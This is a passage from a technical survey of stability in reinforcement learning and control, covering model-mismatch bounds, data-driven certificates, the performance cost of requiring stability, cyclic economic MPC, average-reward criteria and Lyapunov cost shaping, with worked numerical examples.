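The example is the inverted pendulum from the section on discount factors, with B ≈ 9.6 and L ≈ 1.076. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 uses up 0.48 of the reserve, but it also lowers the bracket from 1.019 to 0.993, so the main error terms stop growing. The net effect is a higher tolerance. For an infinite horizon, the published formulas give a permitted μ of about 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ at γ = 1 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 0.95.

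The mismatch in the example is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within both limits, and the theorem guarantees stability for every horizon of at least 45 steps. However, this mismatch comes only from the numerical integration of a known equation. A 1% error in the gravity term would give a μ of about 10⁻³, roughly a hundred times the larger limit. Moldenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may still be fairly conservative.

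In the running example the bracket is 1.75 at γ = 1, and moderate discounting cannot bring it below 1. The guaranteed tolerance falls from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 1 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.95. If the real system is x⁺ = (2 + e)x + u with e > 0, the closed loop is stable for e < K − 1, so the true tolerance is 0.62 at γ = 1 and 0.60 at γ = 0.95. These values are more than two million times the tolerances the theorem guarantees.

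A higher guaranteed tolerance therefore does not prove that the discounted policy is more robust. The actual effect depends on the kind of error. Discounting lowers the gain, so the loop tolerates less growth beyond what the model predicts but more excess actuator strength. If the actuator delivers (1 + b)u, the loop is stable up to b = 0.85 at γ = 1 and up to b = 1.34 at γ = 0.5.

### Guarantees from data

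A mismatch bound requires the user to supply a value for μ. Data-driven methods replace this value with other assumptions about the true system.

| Approach | Assumption about the true system | Noise in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process model | Smooth, with a known bound on how irregular it is | None |
| Known function library | A combination of known functions, with bounded errors in the data | None |
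| Model-free LQR | Linear | Allowed |
| Sampled trajectories only | Settles into a steady distribution at a known minimum rate | Must vanish at the target |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at every point, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause used one in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), which many later papers build on. Their method needs a Lyapunov function W and an initial policy that is stabilising in a small region. The model's error bounds contain the true next state for all states and actions at once, with a chosen probability. The algorithm checks on a grid that W falls even for the worst next state within those bounds, with a margin for the gaps between grid points. It then explores inside the certified region, where the policy can bring the system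 back. The new data tighten the bounds and enlarge the region.

In the running example with K = 1.5 and W = |x|, if the error in the predicted next state is at most 0.1, W is guaranteed to fall wherever 0.5|x| + 0.1 < |x|, which means |x| > 0.2. More data lowers the error bound and so shrinks the interval around the target where a fall is not guaranteed.

The probability statement relies on the smoothness assumption. If the true dynamics are less smooth than the designer assumed, the error bounds are too narrow and the certificate may be false. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the grid also limits the method to systems with few variables.

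*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* makes the stronger structural assumption that the true system has the form ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as x₁, sin x₁ and u, and only the matrix A is unknown. The list may contain unnecessary functions, but it must include every function that appears in the true dynamics. If the data are free of errors and varied enough to distinguish the functions, they determine A exactly, and the verification methods for neural controllers apply without change.

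When the measured derivatives contain errors, many different matrices can fit the data. The training condition then requires W to decrease for all of them, so one controller must stabilise every system that could have produced the data. A discrete-time analogue is x⁺ = ax + u with a unknown. One measurement at x = 1 with an error of at most 0.1 might show that a is between 1.9 and 2.1. The controller u = −Kx stabilises every system in that range if K is between 1.1 and 2.9.

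The researchers tested this on a pendulum with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each derivative. The solver dReal verified the condition for angles up to 3.14 radians and angular velocities up to 2, except in a small ball around the target. Certification was harder with more samples because the method bounds the total error by assuming that every sample could be wrong by the maximum amount, so errors never average out. It still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

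The linearised test that covers the excluded ball needs a bound on the second derivatives of the closed loop. This bound is estimated as the largest value over a dense sample, so this step is not formally verified. The margin is comfortable for the pendulum, where the excluded ball has radius 0.05 and the linear argument covers a radius of 0.21. For the levitated iron ball, the corresponding radii are 0.04 and 0.062, so the proof would fail if the true second derivatives were about 55% above the sampled maximum. The guarantee also assumes that disturbances affect only data collection, not the controller in operation.

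For linear systems, learning methods can tolerate noise without an explicit model. Zhang and Jia (2025), in *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method*, find a stabilising gain by solving a series of discounted problems with a changing discount factor, much like the annealing methods described earlier. *A Fully Data-Driven Value Iteration for Stochastic LQR* (2025) proves that when disturbances are small, value iteration from data ends up close to the optimal solution. An approximate solution is often enough for stability. In the running example at γ = 1, the exact value of P is 4.24, but any estimate above 1 gives a stabilising gain.

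### Stability from a finite sample

Han and colleagues aim to avoid a model altogether and judge stability from M sampled trajectories of T steps each. They seek mean-square stability, E‖xₖ‖² → 0, which already rules out persistent additive noise. Let c(x) be ‖x‖² capped at a maximum c̄, and let W be a candidate Lyapunov function between two multiples of c(x), with a₂c(x) as the upper one. The test is a single inequality:

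average over all samples of [ W(x⁺) − W(x) + a₃c(x) ] ≤ −ε.

By the theorem, if the condition holds and T is large enough, the system is mean-square stable with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as M grows.

But the two conditions contradict each other. Along a trajectory, the differences W(x⁺) − W(x) telescope to the last value of W minus the first, which is at least −a₂c̄. The average can therefore not be below −a₂c̄/T, so the test can succeed only if

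ε ≤ a₂c̄/T.

The requirement on T amounts to

ε ≥ (a₂ + a₃)c̄/T^(1−η),

where η, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the closed loop settles into its steady distribution. The second limit is always above the first, so no data set can satisfy both, and the theorem as printed never applies. The published experiment does not meet the requirement on T either. It uses 250 steps per trajectory, but its settings would require at least 150,000.

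In a steady distribution the expected value of W is constant, so with unlimited data the test reduces to whether the average of c(x) is zero. A finite sample can show that an average is probably small, but not that it is exactly zero, so better constants would not solve the problem. Such data could support a weaker claim, such as an upper bound on the steady-state mean square.

The learning algorithm does not depend on the theorem. Han and colleagues differentiate the left side of the test with respect to the policy's parameters. The resulting gradient is almost the same as in REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient method that makes an action more likely when low costs follow it, except that W at the end of the trajectory counts as an extra cost. This extra cost, much like the terminal cost in a predictive controller, penalises policies that keep costs low for T steps but end in a bad state.

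In a simulation of a cart and pole with three possible forces, the new algorithm brought the cart to the centre and kept the pole upright, while ordinary REINFORCE let the cart drift and the pole oscillate. The new algorithm's policy still cannot be mean-square stable in the strict sense if it keeps choosing actions at random, because it gives every force a positive probability in every state. It therefore sometimes pushes the cart away from the target even when the cart is already there with the pole perfectly upright.

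## What the stability requirement costs in performance

If the discounted optimum is already stabilising, requiring stability changes nothing. Otherwise, every stabilising policy has a higher discounted cost than the optimum. This increase, the price of stability, can reach 45% in the running example at γ = 0.1 but is below 0.1% in another linear system. A method can add to this increase by excluding good stabilising policies.

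### The price in the running example

Let K⋆ be the discounted-optimal gain. Any other gain K adds (1 + γP)(K − K⋆)²x² to the cost at each step, and the discounted sum of these terms is

V(x) − V⋆(x) = (1 + γP)(K − K⋆)² x² / (1 − γ(2 − K)²).

For γ < 1/3, K⋆ is below 1, and V increases with K throughout the stabilising interval 1 < K < 3. Performance therefore improves as K decreases towards 1, but K = 1 is not stabilising, so there is no best stabilising gain.

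| γ | Optimal cost from x = 1 | Limit as K → 1 | Price | Cost with K = 1.1 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 2.11 | 71% | 2.30 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 45% | 2.40 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.50 | 12% | 2.64 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 2.84 | 2.86 | 0.6% | 2.92 | 2.8% |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.03 | 0.9% |

The performance lost by requiring stability falls quickly as γ increases, because it depends on the square of the distance between K⋆ and the stabilising interval. This distance is 0.73 at γ = 0.1 and 0.08 at γ = 0.3. The loss is zero for γ ≥ 1/3.

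In practice a designer needs a stability margin, such as K ≥ 1.1. With K = 1.01, the state takes 69 steps to halve, and the loop becomes unstable if the true growth factor is 2.02 instead of 2. With K = 1.1, the state halves in seven steps, and the loop stays stable for growth factors below 2.1. At γ = 0.1, this margin raises the performance loss from 45% to 57%.

Even with the margin, the policy's undiscounted cost from x = 1 is 11.6, compared with 4.24 for the best policy. Moving from K = 1.1 to K = 1.01 lowers the discounted cost by 7% but makes the undiscounted cost almost nine times as large. If γ = 0.1 reflects a real preference for early savings, the undiscounted cost does not matter. But if someone chose γ for convenience, a larger γ would help more than a stability constraint, which only prevents divergence and leaves an objective that gives almost no weight to later costs.

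The price of 45% also applies only to linear feedback without memory. As the section on policy classes showed, a policy with memory can do better by delaying the correction. If it follows the unstable optimum at γ = 0.1 and then switches to K = 1.5, the results are:

| Steps before the switch | Price | Largest state from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118% | 1 |
| 1 | 35% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 11% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 5.2 |
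| 5 | 0.3% | 15.7 |

Requiring stability alone therefore imposes no minimum loss of performance here. The loss becomes substantial only when the designer also limits the size of the excursion or the form of the policy. De Brusse and colleagues, who study memoryless linear feedback, credit Leonid Mirkin with pointing out that more general controllers deserve attention.

### Near-optimal feedback for linear systems

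For linear systems with several state variables, de Brusse and colleagues give two ways to compute a stabilising feedback when the discounted optimum is unstable. Both keep γ fixed and use linear matrix inequalities (LMIs).

The *cost-bound design* finds a quadratic upper bound on the discounted cost and a quadratic Lyapunov function for the real closed loop, minimising the bound at a given starting state x₀. To make the conditions on both functions linear, it writes the feedback as u = YG⁻¹x and uses the same auxiliary matrix G in both sets of conditions. The *nearest-gain design* ignores the cost and looks for a stabilising feedback matrix close to the discounted-optimal one. Finding the nearest such matrix is a non-convex problem, so the LMIs minimise an upper bound on the distance instead.

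The test case is the earlier two-variable system, whose optimal closed loop is unstable for γ between about 0.02 and 0.12. From x₀ = (1, 1), the cost under the cost-bound design is up to 30% higher than the unconstrained optimum, depending on γ. Under the nearest-gain design it is never more than 0.1% higher, and 16 other starting states gave similar results.

The second figure is so low because the two-variable system is stable without control, so a small correction to the optimal policy is enough, whereas the running example needs strong feedback at every step. At γ = 0.1, the optimal policy for the two-variable system is u = 0.208x₁ + 0.014x₂, and its closed loop is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.02. Lowering the second coefficient to 0.008 is just enough for stability and raises the cost by less than 0.01%. Lowering it to −0.005, so that the state eventually shrinks by 5% per step,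 raises the cost by about 0.07%. In the running example, the same rate of decay raises the cost by 51%.

The cost-bound design gives u = −0.008x₁ − 0.141x₂ at this γ. The closed-loop eigenvalues are about 0.12 and 0, so this feedback brings the state to the target far faster than stability requires, and its cost is 10% above the optimum. The stability requirement accounts for almost none of this increase. The increase probably comes from the shared matrix G, which can exclude good feedbacks when there are several state variables but excludes none when there is only one.

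De Brusse and colleagues also adapt policy iteration so that every policy it produces is stabilising. Starting from a stabilising gain, each round takes

K_new = αK_PI + (1 − α)K_old,

where K_PI is the gain that ordinary policy iteration would choose. Since eigenvalues change continuously with the gain, some α > 0 always keeps the new gain stabilising. The discounted cost never rises from any starting state. In a test at γ = 0.1 that started from the cost-bound design, the matrix that defines the policy's cost was close to the optimal one after 40 rounds. The remaining difference levelled off at around 10⁻³, since the optimum itself is unstable.

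The theorem guarantees improvement in every round, but the method can stop before it reaches the best stabilising policy. This happens in the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u₁ + u₂ with cost x² + u₁² + u₂² when γ is close to 0. Ordinary policy iteration would make the gains almost zero, so the blended gains move from (K₁, K₂) = (0.2, 1.3) straight towards zero and stop at the edge of the stabilising set, near (0.13, 0.87). The cost there is 1.77 from x = 1, while gains near (0.5, 0.5) give a cost of 1.5.

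### When a cycle is better than a steady state

Settling at a steady state is sometimes the wrong goal. Zanon and colleagues simulate a stirred tank in which substance A turns into substance B. The action, which the controller chooses once a minute, is the flow q through the tank, between 0 and 20 litres per minute. The stage cost is 2qc − 1.5q, where c is the concentration of A, so flow is profitable only while c is below 0.75. The best steady state is c = 0.5 with q = 4, which earns 2 per minute.

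In this model, a simple cycle earns more than staying at the steady state. The cycle stops the flow for two minutes, then flushes the tank at 20 litres per minute for one minute. During the pause c falls from 0.79 to 0.355, and the cycle earns 5.27 per minute on average. With γ = 0.9, as in the simulation, a policy that starts at the steady state and then cycles earns a discounted total of about 52, compared with 20 for a policy that stabilises the steady state and so has to remain there.

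Zanon and colleagues impose stability through a planner whose 100-step plan must end at the steady state. Its quadratic stage cost penalises distance from that state, and every eigenvalue of the cost matrix must be at least 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 rounds of Q-learning, the eigenvalues are 31.5, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴. Two are at the lower limit, so the stability constraint changes the solution. They report the learned parameters and the temporal-difference error but not the profit, so their results do not show how much profit is lost by requiring stability.

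The advantage of cycling also depends on how the model calculates profit. The stage cost applies the concentration at the start of each minute to the whole minute's flow, although flushing raises c during the minute. If we add up the cost continuously instead, the same cycle earns only 1.31 per minute, and no cycle can beat the steady state. For a cycle with average flow q̄ and average concentration c̄, the mass balance gives an average cost of 0.5q̄ − 8c̄ and requires q̄ ≥ 4c̄/(1 − c̄), so the average cost cannot be lower than −2, the cost of the steady state.

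Cycling is better justified in other systems. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2020), in *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control*, mention water networks and heating systems that follow daily changes in price or temperature, power generation with kites, and some nonlinear chemical reactors. They warn that tracking a reference without regard to the economic cost can give severely suboptimal results.

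For such systems, the designer can require convergence to the best cycle rather than to a point. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control*, a 2019 survey, describes a periodic version of strict dissipativity under which a planner with suitable terminal constraints makes the optimal periodic orbit asymptotically stable. *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) extends such guarantees to a more general setting and also bounds the closed loop's total cost. This total may not converge around a cycle, so the bound uses the average of the partial sums. For example, if the costs alternate between 1 and −1, the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0, and their average tends to 0.5. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead relaxes the target from one steady state to a set of equally good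 ones.

A planner that knows the best cycle may still never join it. Köhler and colleagues give an example with three states, where ε is a small positive number:

| Move | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 1 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 + ε |
| 2 → 1 | −1 |

Alternating between states 1 and 2 costs only ε/2 per step on average. A planner that starts at 0, looks two steps ahead and must end on this cycle can wait one step and then move to 1, at a cost of 1, or move to 1 and then to 2, at a cost of 1 + ε. It waits, and does so again each time it replans, so it stays at 0 forever at a cost of 1 per step. A longer horizon does not help if it has an even number of steps. Köhler and colleagues fix this with a terminal cost that depends on where on the cycle the plan ends. Adding half the cost of the next move on the cycle lowers the cost of leaving immediately to 0.5 + ε and raises the cost of waiting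 to 1.5 + ε/2, so the planner leaves at once.

### The price that the method adds

The next table compares several methods from earlier sections on the running example. Discounted costs use γ = 0.1, and all costs are computed starting from x = 1.

| Requirement or method | Gain K | Discounted cost | Price | Undiscounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability alone (limit) | 1 | 2.22 | 45% | infinite |
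| Stable planner, 40 steps, terminal gain 1.2 | 1.02 | 2.26 | 47% | 50.5 |
| x² must fall by 10% per step | 1.05 | 2.31 | 51% | 21.1 |
| Stable planner, 1 step, terminal gain 1.2 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 57% | 11.6 |
| Undiscounted rewriting without terminal cost | 1.42 | 3.13 | 104% | 4.53 |
| γ raised to 1 | 1.62 | 3.67 | 140% | 4.24 |
| Reward based only on x² | 2 | 5.00 | 227% | 5.00 |

The constraints in the second to fourth rows add between 2 and 12 percentage points to the 45%. The increase has some benefit, because the higher gains also make the state converge faster. The last three methods change the objective, so they perform poorly by the discounted measure but much better in the long run.

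The unnecessary loss in performance is clearer when the optimal policy is already stabilising. For an objective with γ = 0.5, the optimal gain is K = 1.28, which is stabilising, but the state-cost test from the section on discount factors certifies stability only above γ = 0.75. A designer who relies on this test and raises γ to 0.75 gets K = 1.5, which raises the discounted cost at γ = 0.5 by 4.3%.

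As Zanon and colleagues acknowledge, the stability conditions for predictive controllers may exclude some stabilising policies, so an active constraint does not prove that requiring stability reduces performance. In the reactor model it does, because cycling earns more. Elsewhere, the constraint may only be excluding a stabilising policy that the method cannot certify. A designer can check by testing the unconstrained policy separately, using its eigenvalues if the system is linear or simulation if not. Comparing several designs also helps, as it did with the nearest-gain design and the 30% above. A certificate can also understate the region where a policy works, as with the certified regions described earlier.

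### Raising the discount factor

The simplest alternative to a constraint is a higher γ. This works best when the discounted cost doesn't matter in itself. In *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* and in discount annealing, for instance, discounting is only a computational tool. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge algorithms by total or average reward, even those that optimise a discounted sum. In such cases the fall in undiscounted cost from 11.6 to 4.24 is a real gain, and the 140% loss in the table can be ignored.

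If the discounted objective matters, the designer should raise γ only as far as stability requires. In the running example, optimising for a γ just above 1/3 gives a gain just above 1 and almost the same discounted cost as the constrained solution. Optimising for γ = 0.4 gives a gain of 1.13, and the discounted cost at the true γ of 0.1 is then 61% above the unconstrained optimum. But finding the right value requires knowing the threshold, and the two-variable example shows that a small increase in γ can destroy stability.

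A high γ also makes learning harder. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1 (the instability is in the learning process, not the closed loop). In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, a standard discounted algorithm solved a test task only after careful tuning of γ, and the solution was sensitive to the chosen value.

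### Minimising the average cost

The long-run average cost removes γ altogether. With persistent noise it can also enforce stability without a constraint. If the noise in the running example has variance 1, the average cost of a stabilising gain is

(1 + K²)/(1 − (2 − K)²),

which is also the undiscounted total from x = 1 without noise. Under any other gain the average grows without limit. The minimum is 4.24 at K = 1.618, well inside the stabilising interval.

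Without noise, average cost is much less useful because it ignores transients, as Zanon and colleagues note. Every stabilising gain in the running example then has an average cost of zero, including K = 2.9, whose total cost is 49.5. Average cost also cannot correct a cost function that ignores the state, such as the effort-only cost u². For the reactor model with one-minute sampling, minimising average cost would favour cycling, which is right if profit is the goal but not if the operator needs a steady state.

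*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites a result that any discounted-optimal policy is also optimal under the average-reward criterion when γ is close enough to 1. *EVAL* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that average-reward algorithms outperformed discounted ones on simulated continuous-control tasks.

The strongest case for average reward in these sources concerns safety. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) want to find the probability that a noisy system never leaves a permitted set (*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*). They give a reward of 1 for each step inside the set. If the system leaves, it stays outside and the reward is 0 from then on. The long-run average along a trajectory is therefore 1 if the system never leaves and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability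 that the system never leaves.

Tests on a double integrator and an inverted pendulum used grids of about 26,000 and 40,000 states. The safe set from an earlier discounted method changed with the discount rate, while the average-reward set matched the undiscounted one. The running time of the average-reward linear program also grew more slowly with grid size than that of value iteration for the discounted problem. Requiring certainty can be restrictive. For the pendulum, the set of starting states that are safe with probability 40% is almost twice as large as the set that is safe with certainty. However, a designer who needs stability still has to prove it separately.

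### Adding a Lyapunov term to the cost

A designer can also change the stage cost so that a policy with a short effective horizon is stabilising. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add the change in a candidate control Lyapunov function W:

ℓ_new(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + W(x⁺) − W(x).

Unlike the reward based only on x², this keeps the original stage cost. Summing the added terms with discounting gives

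−W(x₀) + (1 − γ)[W(x₁) + γW(x₂) + γ²W(x₃) + …].

The first term does not depend on the policy, so the change amounts to a penalty of (1 − γ)W(x⁺) at each step. This penalty is large when γ is low and disappears at γ = 1, where the optimal policy is unchanged.

If every state has an action that makes the new stage cost zero or negative, the optimal policy is stabilising for every γ. In the running example, W = px² meets this condition when p ≥ 4.24, that is, when W is at least as large as the undiscounted optimal value function. With p = 4.24, the optimal gain is 1.618 for every γ. A learner can then find the best undiscounted policy by looking only one step ahead, but it must already know the undiscounted optimal value function.

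The condition is stricter than stability requires. At γ = 0 the new problem is the same as one-step planning with terminal cost px², for which any p > 1 gives a stabilising policy. A p just above 1 gives a gain just above 1, which has a lower discounted cost but a smaller stability margin.

The new cost also tolerates larger learning errors. If V⋆(x) ≤ Cx² in the running example, the theorem allows the learned policy's cost to exceed the optimum by up to δx², for any δ < 1/(1 − γ) − C. At γ = 0.9, the limit on δ is 5.8 for the original cost and 10 for the new cost with p = 4.24.

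Westenbroek and colleagues tested the method on real robots with γ = 0:

- A four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learned to follow commanded speeds much more accurately from five minutes of data. In a separate test with an extra load of a third of its own mass, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third.
- For a cart and pole, they first trained a policy in simulation with γ = 0.999 and used its value function as W. After one ten-second trial on the real machine, the adjusted policy could swing the pole upright. After a second trial it could also recover from several pushes.

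In simulation, the quadruped reached a low tracking error after about 2,000 steps, compared with 24,000 for a standard cost. These results do not prove stability, because W came from simplified or simulated models. The method depends on W being a reasonable guess for the real system. With tighter action limits on a simulated pendulum, W became a worse guess because the motor could no longer lower it at every step. The method still worked, but the learner needed a moderate γ to look further ahead.

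Adding a term to an economic cost can also make cycling unattractive. The nonlinear example from Zanon and Gros in the section on rewriting has the same concentration dynamics as the reactor, approximated with 0.1-minute steps, but its cost includes the extra term 0.1(q − 4)². Its optimal policy is stabilising for every γ. In the one-minute model, the same term would add nothing at the steady flow q = 4, but it would add 9.6 per minute to the cost of the three-minute cycle, which is more than the cycle earns. If changing the flow wears out pumps or disturbs later stages of the plant, the term corrects an omission in the cost. Otherwise it hides the cost of stability, because the new objective no longer counts the profit lost by not cycling.
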